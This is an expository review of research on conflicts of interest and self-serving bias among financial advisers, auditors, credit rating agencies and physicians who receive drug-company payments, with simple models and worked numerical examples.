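In their main experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see the commission or the ball first. Among 712 people who worked in finance, insurance or legal services, 45 percent wanted to see the commission first, compared with 55 percent of a general online sample. Few said they were indifferent, and many in the online sample would pay for their choice. Forty-one percent still chose to see the commission first when that cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, and 30 percent chose to see the ball first when that cost the same.

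Among the professionals who chose to see the ball before learning their commission, 53 percent said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 7 percent of those who chose the commission first. One adviser wanted to learn the commission later "so that I wasn't tempted to make a decision out of greed". In a separate task, 54.5 percent of those who preferred the ball first chose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice, compared with 31 percent of the others.

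The researchers gave advisers their preferred order only three times in four, to test whether those who chose to see the commission first would have given selfish advice anyway. When advisers got their choice, those who wanted to see the commission first were 19.5 percentage points more likely than the others to recommend the product that paid them. When advisers did not get their choice, the two groups gave the same advice. Those who wanted to see the commission first were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give self-serving advice if they got that order than if they did not, so the order itself affected their advice.

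### A simple model of what an adviser can defend

A small model helps to explain why removing justifications can work when changing the pay does not. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not an estimate from these experiments. Suppose an adviser is valuing a share in a private company and earns more for a higher valuation. The adviser's honest estimate is m, and the report is r. Each extra dollar in the report earns a reward of b. Straying from the honest estimate damages the adviser's self-image, at a cost of (k/2)(r − m)², so small departures are cheap and large ones are expensive. Finally, U is the highest value that the adviser can defend, to other people or in private. The adviser chooses r to maximise

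b × r − (k/2)(r − m)², with r no higher than U.

Raising the report by one more dollar brings in b and adds k(r − m) to the self-image cost. The two balance when r − m equals b/k. If that point lies above U, the adviser stops at U, so

r = min(m + b/k, U).

Suppose m is $14 and b/k is $5. Without a limit, the adviser would report $19. If the most favourable defensible value, U, is $17, the adviser reports $17, a bias of $3. If a stricter valuation standard lowers U to $15, the bias falls to $1, even though the adviser's pay and conscience are unchanged.

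| Strength of incentive (b/k) | Report when U = $17 | Report when U = $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $14.50 | $14.50 |
| 2 | $16 | $15 |
| 5 | $17 | $15 |
| 10 | $17 | $15 |

Doubling the reward from 5 to 10 doesn't change the report, because the adviser has already gone as far as the standard allows. A modest pay cut doesn't change it either, for the same reason. The reward would have to fall by more than 40 percent, from 5 to below 3, if U is $17, and by more than 80 percent if U is $15. Where standards are loose, a small incentive can therefore bias a report as much as a large one, and vague accounting rules and unsettled safety standards both leave U high.

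The result of *Bribing the Self* fits this model if removing every justification brings U down to m. The model also suggests why minimal justifications were enough to sustain the bias. A valuation can move by a few cents, but a recommendation must favor one of two investments, so even a weak argument may change it. Evidence on the effect of pay is less direct. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found that the order of information mattered about as much when they raised the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold, but those groups had only 275 and 110 people, and the test measured the effect of order, not total bias.

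The model assumes that U is fixed, but higher pay might make an adviser search harder for arguments, which would raise U and allow more bias. A large enough reward might also lead an adviser to exceed U and lie, in which case the risk of exposure matters more than self-image. The model also keeps the honest estimate, m, at $14, so it describes an adviser who could still give that figure if asked. In a sincerely biased adviser, m would rise. It would still stop at $17, unless last year's valuation became an argument for a higher one this year, as it did for the auditor in Moore and colleagues' example.

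### How much advisers notice

Beliefs shift in these experiments, but by less than the advice does. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia measured how far advisers moved their estimates after seeing the ball, compared with what Bayes' theorem requires. When the ball conflicted with the commission, advisers who chose to learn their commission first, and did, moved 27 percent of the correct distance, measured in log-odds. Those who chose to see the ball first, and did, moved 35 percent. After a worthless ball, the correct probability that B is bad is 75 percent, whereas these two rates imply beliefs of about 57 and 59 percent.

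Product B is worth recommending only if the probability that it is bad is below 50 percent, so an adviser with the average belief in either group should still have recommended A. Some individuals did persuade themselves that the probability was below 50 percent. The first group also responded less to balls that suited them, so some of the difference is due to inattention. But a two-point difference in belief about the product is unlikely to account for a 19.5-point gap in advice. Advisers may have changed their minds about something else, such as whether it is acceptable to take a commission when the evidence is weak, but Saccardo and Serra-Garcia did not measure such beliefs.

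The order of information also doesn't account for most of the biased advice. Even among advisers who saw the ball first, 62 percent recommended the worse product when it paid them a commission. Some were probably confused or liked A's known odds, since 16 percent recommended A even when both the ball and the commission favoured B. Many of the others probably knew that the evidence favoured the other product and chose the 15-cent commission. That would be conscious bias, which may be more common in an experiment with anonymous clients and no professional duties than in a real practice.

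People sometimes make excuses that they half notice, which falls between full self-deception and a plain lie. The best evidence of this is that some advisers were willing to pay 5 cents to learn about their commission sooner. Every adviser learned of it before making a recommendation, so someone who simply meant to take the money had no reason to pay, while someone who expected to find the choice uncomfortable did. One adviser wanted to know about the commission first to be "less tempted" by the ball, which in this game meant less tempted to give good advice.

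Curiosity or confusion could also explain the payments. When the commission was 1 cent, 13 percent of advisers paid 5 cents to see it first, so they cannot have been doing it for profit. The share rose to 41 percent at 15 cents, but people may also be more curious about a larger sum. To rule out curiosity, the researchers had third parties choose the order for an adviser without seeing the information themselves. They more often chose to show the ball first when their own pay depended on the client getting good advice. In the December 2020 version of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's paper, outsiders asked to forecast the effect of order got its average size about right, which suggests that many people understand how this bias works, at least in others.

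Advisers who asked to see the commission first behaved more selfishly when they did see it first, even though some philosophers have argued that people cannot set out to deceive themselves because knowing the plan would spoil it. Wanting to be fair did not fully protect advisers either. Among those who had asked to see the ball first, the ones who were shown the commission first instead were 9 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them.

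## Auditors who are paid by the companies they audit

Auditors can often favor a client and still believe they are being fair, because accounting rules leave many questions to judgment and the client answers them first. American law requires every company with publicly traded shares to pay for an audit, and a committee of the company's board chooses the audit firm. The auditor decides whether the accounts follow the American accounting rules, called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Most companies get a clean opinion. An auditor who disagrees with the accounts can give a qualified or adverse opinion. One who doubts that the company will survive can give a going-concern warning, which makes it harder for the company to borrow.

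GAAP often calls for estimates. For example, when an asset trades too rarely to have a market price, the company estimates its "fair value" from assumptions. The auditor seldom produces its own estimate. Moore and colleagues (2006) argue that this invites bias, because people are more willing to go along with someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves.

Auditors have a reason to go along with clients whose business they want to keep. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) summarises a theory that the economist DeAngelo published in 1981. A new auditor has to learn the client's systems, so the first audit costs more than the fee, and the auditor profits only if the client stays. Suppose the fee is $1 million a year, and the work costs $1.2 million in the first year and $900,000 in each later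 one. The auditor breaks even at the end of the third year and profits after that. A client that threatens to leave puts those later profits at risk, and the threat is greater if the auditor also hopes to sell it other services. By 1999, non-audit services such as consulting and tax advice brought the major accounting firms 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profits, according to Moore and colleagues. They add that a partner's career often depends on one client, even though a large firm may not.

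Only about 5 percent of companies change auditors each year, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. At that rate the average relationship would last about 20 years, so an auditor who loses a client loses a lot of future income. Companies whose profits fall just short of analysts' forecasts are more likely to fire their auditors, according to Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023). An auditor who insists on a slightly lower profit figure can therefore lose the client.

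### The same accounts, judged for different clients

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether working auditors lean towards whoever hires them. They recruited 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each read five hypothetical cases in which GAAP gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them to examine the company. Nine participants later withdrew their answers.

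In one case, a sporting goods chain sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all $1.28 million in fees as income for the current year. Some of that money paid for discounts in later years, but nobody knew how long a lifetime member would keep shopping there. The auditors had to say whether they accepted the company's accounting and what figure they would have used.

Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for an investor (an average of 1.45 versus 1.05 approvals in five cases, p = .037). The company's auditors also chose somewhat more favourable figures of their own, but the researchers reported that difference as not significant. They printed F = 4.07 and p = .081 for it, which are inconsistent, because an F of that size would give a p of about .046. The printed averages and spreads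 fit the higher p-value better, so the difference probably was not significant.

This is modest evidence of bias, since only one of the two main measures showed a clear effect. Some of the gap may also be reasonable, because in several cases the investor's auditors judged whether the company was a good investment, which calls for more caution than checking its accounts against GAAP. On the other hand, the auditors had no real client to lose and had good reason to guard against bias. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

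The order of the questions made no significant difference. Auditors who worked out their own figure first were about as likely to approve the company's accounting as those who worked it out afterwards. This does not support the idea that the habit of reviewing someone else's figures causes the bias. Age and years of experience did not affect the results either.

### Agents with a bonus for accuracy

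Real auditors have both a financial stake in their clients and a relationship with them. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same report on E-Settle, a company that helps people resolve disputes online. The buyer and seller each valued the company, and their agents endorsed the valuations or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

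The agents also valued E-Settle in a private report that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as they could, and they earned an extra $3 if their figure came within $3 million of the value chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors ($14 million). Rewarding accuracy in a private report helps distinguish sincere bias from deliberate exaggeration.

The private valuations were still biased. In the second experiment, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages were too far from $14 million to earn the bonus.

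The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour. A third group received $3 plus up to $10 at the client's discretion after the negotiation, much as a satisfied company might give its auditor more work. Pay affected what agents said openly. Only 17 percent of the third group endorsed their client's figure without changes, compared with about half of the others. Two thirds of the changes they suggested made the client's figure more extreme, so they were not being stricter. Pay had no significant effect on agents' private valuations.

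In the third experiment every agent received $9, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and some first talked with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million, and closeness made no significant difference. The valuations of agents who never met their clients favoured those clients by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .11).

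Being on a side was therefore enough to bias people who gained nothing from it. An agent on a fixed fee could only lose money by favouring the client in the private report. Moore and colleagues suggest that pay may even limit the change in belief, because people who argue a case for money can tell themselves they did it for the money. People without that excuse may come to believe the case.

The experiments did not show that money adds to the bias, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't. The second experiment had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of side and pay. A rough calculation from the spread of their answers suggests that if one pay scheme had doubled the gap between the two sides, the experiment would have missed it about half the time. The sums were also small. In the third experiment, the buyers and sellers earned more from a better price, and their private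 valuations were $7.4 million apart, compared with $5.2 million for their agents. The researchers did not test that difference, and the buyers and sellers had a different job from the agents, but the larger gap is what one would expect if a financial stake added to the bias.

Agents may also have repeated in private what they had already said in public simply to be consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. Auditors sign a public opinion every year, so a bias that came from wanting to be consistent would still matter in practice.

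### How much bias the agents noticed

Agents realised that their role had affected them. In the second experiment, they rated the bias in their private valuations at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But when they had to estimate the bias in dollars, they greatly underestimated it.

| Group | Average private valuation | Distance from the experts' $14 million | Agents' own estimate of their bias |
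|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, second experiment | $17.6 million | $3.6 million above | $0.89 million upwards |
| Buyers' agents, second experiment | $9.8 million | $4.2 million below | $0.13 million downwards |
| Sellers' agents, third experiment | $16.5 million | $2.5 million above | $1.14 million upwards |
| Buyers' agents, third experiment | $11.3 million | $2.7 million below | $0.61 million downwards |

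The distances in the table are the average valuations minus $14 million. For sellers' agents in the second experiment, the paper gives $2.9 million instead, which does not match the averages it reports.

The gap between the two sides is a better measure of bias than the distance from the experts' valuations, because some of that distance could be ordinary error. If every agent had corrected for the bias they admitted to, the gap would have fallen from $7.8 million to $6.7 million in the second experiment, and from $5.2 million to $3.5 million in the third. Agents also overestimated their accuracy. In the third experiment, 57 percent bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 percent of valuations were. The agents knew about their bias and tried to be impartial, but they corrected for too little of it.

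### Consulting fees and the quality of accounts

Researchers cannot ask real auditors for a private second opinion on every client, so they look for signs of leniency in published accounts. The most common measure is discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not received in cash, such as sales that customers have yet to pay for. Researchers estimate how large they should be for a company of that kind and treat the rest as the managers' choice:

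discretionary accruals = (profit − cash from operations) − expected accruals.

If a company reports a profit of $10 million but takes in $7 million in cash, its total accruals are $3 million. If a model predicts accruals of $1 million, the remaining $2 million are classed as discretionary. A large discretionary figure may mean that managers stretched their estimates and the auditor let them, or that the model fits that company badly.

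In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work reported more accruals that raised their profits, and were more likely to meet analysts' forecasts. According to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that year after the Enron scandal, relied on this study. At least three later papers disputed the finding. Leading journals seldom publish replications or null results, but they did so here. Francis, an accounting researcher quoted in the meta-analysis, suspected that politics played a part and thought some academics had been sympathetic to refuting a study that had upset the profession.

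The meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.02 between high non-audit fees and poor financial reporting. This is statistically significant, but fees account for only about 0.04 percent of the variation in reporting quality. The correlation was largest, at 0.04, for how investors reacted to reported earnings. It was about 0.03 for going-concern warnings and 0.01 for discretionary accruals. Companies that paid high fees were no more likely to restate (correct) their published accounts.

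Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 publications up to 2022 and reached a similar conclusion. Most found that non-audit fees had no significant effect on the actual quality of audits, although investors usually trusted the accounts less when those fees were high. Of the 19 studies of going-concern warnings in the review, four found that auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings where they were due, ten found no effect, and five had results that depended on the kind of service, the auditor or the period. A newer review, *External Audit Quality* (2025), reports consistent links between auditors' independence and audit quality, but describes audit quality as a contested concept.

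One reason for the conflicting results is that consulting may improve an audit in one way while harming it in another. DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers an error and reports it:

quality = P(discovers the error) × P(reports it once discovered).

Suppose a firm learns about a client's business by consulting for it, which raises its chance of discovering an error from 50 to 60 percent. The firm also becomes less willing to offend the client, so its chance of reporting an error it has discovered falls from 90 to 75 percent. The chance that it both discovers and reports the error is 45 percent either way, so a study of audit quality would find no effect even though the auditor had become less independent. Several studies link tax advice to better audits, so the knowledge gained from it may matter more than any loss of independence. This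 calculation also assumes that dependence on a client affects only reporting, but a sincere bias can keep an auditor from discovering the error.

Quick and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by looking at services that the auditor sells to the client in later years. The auditor cannot yet have learned anything from that work, but may already hope to win it. In 2014, Causholli and colleagues found that these future sales were associated with lower-quality accruals in the United States before Sarbanes-Oxley, but not afterwards. They found no link between future sales and going-concern warnings or restatements.

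The measures are also unreliable. Restatements are probably the best, but they are rare. A missing going-concern warning may mean that the auditor was lenient, or that the auditor's advice helped rescue the company. Studies with significant results are easier to publish, which would make the effect of fees look larger than it is.

A more basic problem is that these studies compare auditors who earn different amounts from their clients but all work for the companies they audit. If being on the client's side causes most of the bias, as the agents' private valuations suggest, auditors with high and low consulting fees could be about equally biased. The archival studies are good evidence against a large effect of consulting fees, but they provide little evidence about whether auditors would be stricter if somebody else hired them.

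### Clients that matter more to the auditor

In *Client Importance and Audit Quality*, Hossain, Coulton and Wang (2023) found that the larger a client's share of a partner's audit fees, the more likely it was to receive a going-concern warning and the smaller its discretionary accruals were. The same was true of a client's share of non-audit fees. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if auditors were more lenient with clients they depend on for income.

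Partners may be more careful with important clients because a failure there would do them the most damage. Companies in trouble also often need more audit work, so they may both pay higher fees and deserve more warnings. An earlier study, *Auditor fees and audit quality*, found that higher total fees went with lower quality on two accrual-based measures, and attributed this to auditors becoming financially tied to their clients. When the meta-analysis used total fees instead of the share from non-audit work, the correlation with poor reporting was 0.009 and not significant.

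### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Credit rating agencies offer a better test, because one of them changed who paid it. These agencies grade bonds according to how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. The effect of the switch is

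(S&P − Moody's after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's before 1974).

Anything that made bonds safer or riskier in general should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it cancels out.

Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. In a 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20 percent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees.

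That last result makes it hard to attribute the rise to an unrelated change at S&P in 1974, which would probably have affected other bonds too. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the position of the investor who paid for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

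Credit ratings can be checked against default rates. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The agencies may have become more lenient over time, or the companies may have learned how to present themselves. Investors seem to have noticed that the ratings were too high, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

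The S&P study is closer to the five accounting cases than to the research on consulting fees, because it compares ratings made for investors with ratings made for issuers. It shows that who pays can influence professional judgments when real money is at stake, but not whether the analysts believed their new ratings. It also cannot separate the effect of the fees from the effect of having issuers as clients.

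### Reputation and liability as counterforces

Real auditors risk lawsuits and ruined careers, unlike the participants in Moore and colleagues' experiments, and some evidence suggests that this risk restrains them. Duh, Lee and Hua (2007) studied Taiwan's Procomp scandal of 2004, after which the auditors involved faced lawsuits and a two-year suspension by the authorities. According to Quick and colleagues' review, higher non-audit fees were associated with lower audit quality in 2003 but not in 2004. Causholli's results for the United States follow the same pattern. Researchers cannot easily tell which change mattered in either country, since American firms, for example, faced a new regulator and a ban on many consulting services at about the same time.

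Bad publicity may also help. The University of Arkansas's *Study Finds ‘Big 4’ Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* reports that the largest firms change their behaviour after critical stories in the national press, especially towards clients with problems like those in the news.

But a reputation for strictness can also lose an auditor business. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, studied adverse opinions on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Audit offices that issued more of these opinions grew more slowly, and companies that had not received one were less likely to choose an auditor with a history of issuing them. Colorado State University puts the difference at 2.8 percent in client growth and 4.2 percent in audit fees. Companies hire their own auditors, and some look for a lenient one even though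 investors may want a strict one.

Legal penalties in Spain, as under the American anti-fraud provision, depend partly on the auditor's state of mind. An auditor who breaches the duty of independence intentionally or through gross negligence commits a "very serious" infraction, which can bring a fine of up to 36,000 euros, a long suspension or removal from the register. Other breaches are only "serious" and carry a fine of up to 18,000 euros or a suspension of up to two years. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2024), in *Measures for enhancing auditor independence*, surveyed Spanish investors and auditors about possible reforms and were surprised by how many of the reforms the auditors supported, including stricter civil liability for themselves. The auditors' support is not evidence that liability works, and some may have had mainly their colleagues in mind.

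## Drug company payments and what physicians prescribe

Auditors get their whole fee from the client, while drug companies mostly give American physicians lunch. A sales representative brings food to the practice, describes a drug's benefits and side effects, answers questions and often leaves free samples. Companies track what each physician prescribes, so they know which practices are worth visiting. In 2012 they spent about $15 billion on face-to-face promotion, or roughly $15,000 per physician, according to figures cited in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020).

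A physician owes patients an impartial choice of drug. A lunch paid for by a drug company creates only a weak conflict of interest, because the physician receives it before writing any prescriptions. At most, a physician who never prescribes the company's drug may get fewer lunches in future. Speaking and consulting fees can create a stronger conflict, because the company can stop hiring a physician who loses interest in its product.

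Since August 2013, American law has required drug companies to report these payments to Open Payments, a public federal database. Each entry lists the physician, the drug, and the value and type of payment. For the drugs they studied, Carey and her co-authors counted nearly four million payments between 2013 and 2015, worth almost $1 billion. More than 95 percent were for food and averaged $16, while the others averaged $1,239. The database excludes free samples and visits where the physician received nothing.

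Physicians who receive payments from a drug company usually prescribe more of its products. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (2021). Of the 101 analyses in those studies, 89 found a positive link, and every study found a link in at least one analysis. However, 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias, and studies that found no link may have gone unpublished.

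The effect of payments is hard to measure, mainly because companies choose which physicians to visit. A payment may change what a physician prescribes (influence), or the company may pay physicians who already favour its drug (selection). Carey and her co-authors found that physicians who later received a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9 percent more, by value, than physicians who never received one.

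Mitchell and colleagues thought two patterns in the studies suggested that payments influence prescribing. In 25 studies, larger or more frequent payments were associated with more prescribing, though this would also happen if companies spent most on the physicians who already prescribed their drugs most. Nine studies found that prescribing rose after the payment, which is harder to explain that way.

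### The same physician before and after a payment

An event study compares the same person's behaviour just before and just after an event, in this case a physician's first recorded payment for a drug. Carey and colleagues linked Open Payments to prescriptions for a 20 percent sample of people in Medicare Part D, the federal programme that insures elderly and disabled Americans for prescription drugs. For physician p, drug d and month t, their equation is

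y(p,d,t) = Σ β(r) × Paid(p,d,t,r) + Γ × X(p,d,t) + a(p,d) + m(d,t) + ε(p,d,t).

Here y is the amount prescribed, measured in patients, days' supply or spending. Paid equals 1 if month t is r months after the physician's first payment for that drug, and 0 otherwise. For months before the payment, r is negative. The sum omits r = −1, so the month just before the payment is the baseline. Each β(r) is the change in prescribing from that baseline. For example, β(3) is the change three months after the payment.

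The term a(p,d) is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each combination of physician and drug. It accounts for influences on that physician's use of that drug that don't change over time, such as a large practice or a long-standing preference. A second fixed effect, m(d,t), accounts for changes in the drug's use among all physicians in a given month, perhaps because of television advertising. X represents payments for competing drugs, Γ is their effect, and ε is the unexplained variation.

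Suppose one physician's patients spend $300 a month on a drug before the physician's first company-paid lunch and $330 afterwards, while spending by patients of a physician who receives no company payments goes from $200 to $210. Comparing the two after the lunch gives a gap of $120, but $100 of that existed before the lunch. The event study estimates the payment's effect as $20, which is the $30 rise minus the $10 rise that occurred without a payment.

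This method would still give a misleading result if representatives tended to visit physicians who were about to prescribe more anyway. In that case, prescribing would probably have started to rise before the payment. Carey and her co-authors found no such trend in the year before the payment, and the increase began in the month of the payment.

In the first six months, spending on the promoted drug rose by 5.2 percent and the number of patients taking it by 2.2 percent. Spending rose faster than patient numbers because the effect came mainly from expensive drugs. Averaged over the first year, spending was 7.6 percent higher, but by the end of that year it had returned to about its old level. These figures usually reflect more than one lunch, since physicians received an average of 2.8 payments for the drug within a year, including the first.

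Payments of $20 or less raised monthly spending by $11 in the first six months, almost as much as the $12 for payments of all sizes, so a cap on the value of gifts would probably change little. The researchers estimated, very roughly, that 2.8 visits cost a company about $600 and brought in about $3,050 in extra revenue over the year, which gives companies good reason to keep paying for small lunches.

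Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, used a similar design for cancer drugs that physicians administer. Meals made up 97 percent of the payments, and 90 percent of payments were below $35. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4.1 percent over the twelve months after the first payment. The increase began in the month of the payment and faded within a year. To get a clean baseline, the researchers required a year without payments before the first one, which excluded the physicians with the closest ties to drug companies.

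Cancer physicians also had a larger financial stake, separate from the lunch. Medicare paid them 104.3 percent of a drug's average sales price, whatever they had paid for it. A physician who bought at the average price would make $430 on a $10,000 drug but only $43 on a $1,000 drug. The event study does not measure how much this affected prescribing, because the rule applied both before and after the lunch.

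### One more lunch or a whole relationship

A study of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, produced a much larger estimate. In *Physician-Industry Interactions* (2018), Grennan, Myers and colleagues found that payments from the makers of Lipitor and Crestor increased cardiologists' prescribing of the promoted drug by 73 percent. The final version of the paper, *No Free Lunch?* (2024), estimated a 34 percent increase for the average physician. The drop suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers model prescribing, but even 34 percent is several times the effect in the event studies.

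In the statin study, Grennan, Aaron Chatterji and their co-authors wanted to estimate the effect of a physician's whole relationship with a company's sales representatives, which is what a ban on meals would remove. These relationships often last for years, and in an event study the physician's fixed effect absorbs whatever an old relationship has already done. If a cardiologist has had lunch with the representatives since 2005, comparing prescriptions in March and April 2014 shows only what the latest lunch added. The study therefore compared different physicians with one another.

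To do this without simply comparing physicians whom companies had chosen with those they had not, the researchers used the rules of nearby teaching hospitals. When a large hospital restricts sales visits, a company has less reason to send representatives to the area, so independent cardiologists nearby also get fewer meals. The researchers treated this as a source of variation unrelated to those cardiologists' own preferences. In its simplest form, the calculation is

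effect of meals = difference in prescribing between areas / difference in the share of physicians who get meals.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60 percent of cardiologists get meals in areas with lax hospitals and 50 percent do in areas with strict ones. If prescribing is 3.4 percent higher in the lax areas, the estimated effect of meals is 3.4 percent divided by 0.10, or 34 percent. Any small difference in prescribing that had another cause would also be multiplied by ten, which is why the researchers adjusted for many characteristics of physicians, hospitals and markets.

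The final version also shows that the effect varied among physicians. It was nearly twice the average at the 90th percentile of responsiveness and not statistically different from zero at the 10th. Companies aimed their meals at responsive physicians who would otherwise have prescribed relatively little of their drugs. Selection can therefore make the effect of meals look smaller than it is, as well as larger.

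### How payments reach unpaid colleagues

Companies also hire a few physicians to speak or consult, partly hoping that others will follow their example. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, studied payments for three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, from 2014 to 2016. For each drug, about a third of primary care physicians and heart specialists received food. Fewer than 1 percent received fees for speaking, consulting or similar work, but these fees made up two thirds of the money.

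Each quarter in which a physician received food raised prescribing of the drug by 5 percent, and each quarter with a fee raised it by 6 percent. The increase from fees amounted to six times as many patients, because physicians who received fees already prescribed much more. The effect of payments is harder to isolate here than in the study by Carey, Lieber and Miller, because paid physicians' prescribing was already rising before their first payment. Agha and Zeltzer had to assume that it would have kept rising at the same rate without the payments.

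The effect on colleagues is easier to trust in one respect, because the company did not choose them to receive a fee. Agha and Zeltzer counted two physicians as colleagues if they shared at least 11 Medicare patients in a year. After one received a fee, each colleague prescribed 1.8 percent more of the drug. That was about 0.02 extra patients per quarter, compared with 0.37 for the paid physician. But paid physicians had 62 colleagues on average, so the combined effect on colleagues was more than three times the effect on the paid physician.

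The effect was stronger between physicians who shared more patients, but no stronger between those in the same practice. This suggests that physicians learned from the prescriptions they saw rather than from conversations at work. A family doctor whose patient returns from a cardiologist with a Xarelto prescription may reasonably take it as expert advice. The family doctor gets none of the drug company's payment to the cardiologist and may judge the evidence honestly, but that evidence includes a prescription the payment helped to produce.

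This kind of copying could also make the statin estimate too high. Physicians at hospitals with strict rules prescribe less of the promoted drugs, and independent cardiologists nearby might follow their example even if they get as many lunches as before. The calculation would wrongly attribute that difference to meals.

### Do sales visits inform physicians?

The drug industry's main defence of sales visits is that they keep physicians up to date. An increase in prescribing after a visit is not evidence against this, because a physician who learns that a drug works well should prescribe it more. Researchers have therefore looked at which drugs physicians prescribe after receiving payments, and which patients they prescribe them to.

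Carey, Lieber and Miller collected clinical measures of how well drugs in three classes work. For statins, they used the average reduction in LDL, or "bad", cholesterol. If representatives were misleading physicians into choosing worse drugs, the average effectiveness of their prescriptions should have fallen. The researchers found no change and could rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. They also found no meaningful improvement, which counts against the industry's claim. But an average for each drug does not measure whether the drug suited the patient who received it, and it does not account for price.

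They also examined five major drugs that lost patent protection, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Physicians who had received payments for the branded drug moved patients to the cheaper generic at least as quickly as others did. That is reassuring for patients but a weak test of physicians' independence, because pharmacists can often substitute a generic without asking the physician, and companies had sharply reduced or stopped their payments by the time the generics arrived. An earlier study by Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft used physicians' distance from company headquarters to predict who would be paid, and found that payments shifted prescribing from generics to brands.

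A more direct test is whether patients live longer. None of the 19 studies reviewed in *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017) had measured clinical outcomes. Carey, Daly and Li found no fall in one-year mortality among physicians' cancer-drug patients after the physicians received payments, and could rule out a fall of more than 0.74 percentage points. The physicians had also begun treating patients with a lower predicted risk of death, which should have reduced mortality even if the drugs had no effect.

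For comparison, the researchers calculated from published estimates that new immunotherapies should have reduced mortality by about 2 points. That benchmark is too high because it assumes that the payment changed every patient's treatment, whereas total spending on cancer drugs rose by only about 9 percent. Nine percent of 2 points is roughly 0.2 points, which is also about the largest benefit consistent with the data after adjustment for patients' health. The study found no sign that the extra prescriptions saved lives, but it cannot quite rule out the small benefit expected from the trials.

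Evidence on blood thinners suggests that some of the extra prescriptions went to unsuitable patients. Agha and Zeltzer found that food payments increased prescribing by 1.7 percent among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, whether their risk of bleeding was high or low. Bleeding is the main danger of these drugs, so better-informed physicians should have become more careful with high-risk patients. Some of those patients may still have needed the drug, because a person can be at high risk of both bleeding and stroke. But prescribing also did not improve when judged by a second guideline, which estimates how much a patient stands to gain from treatment. Carey, Daly and Li cite similar evidence from cancer care, where *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (2023) linked marketing to treatment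 that departs from guidelines.

Promotion can also help patients without teaching physicians anything. By the end of 2011, Lipitor had been on the market for 15 years and Crestor for 8, so cardiologists had little left to learn about either. Grennan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that meals probably worked as persuasion or reminders. That can still help patients, because many who should take statins do not. Following the 2013 American guidelines fully would have increased statin use by 24 percent. In the final version of their study, the researchers estimated that the payments left patients better off overall, even though they moved many patients from generics to brands that cost about seven times as much. That estimate assumes the additional patients who took statins because of the payments gained about as much as patients in clinical trials did.

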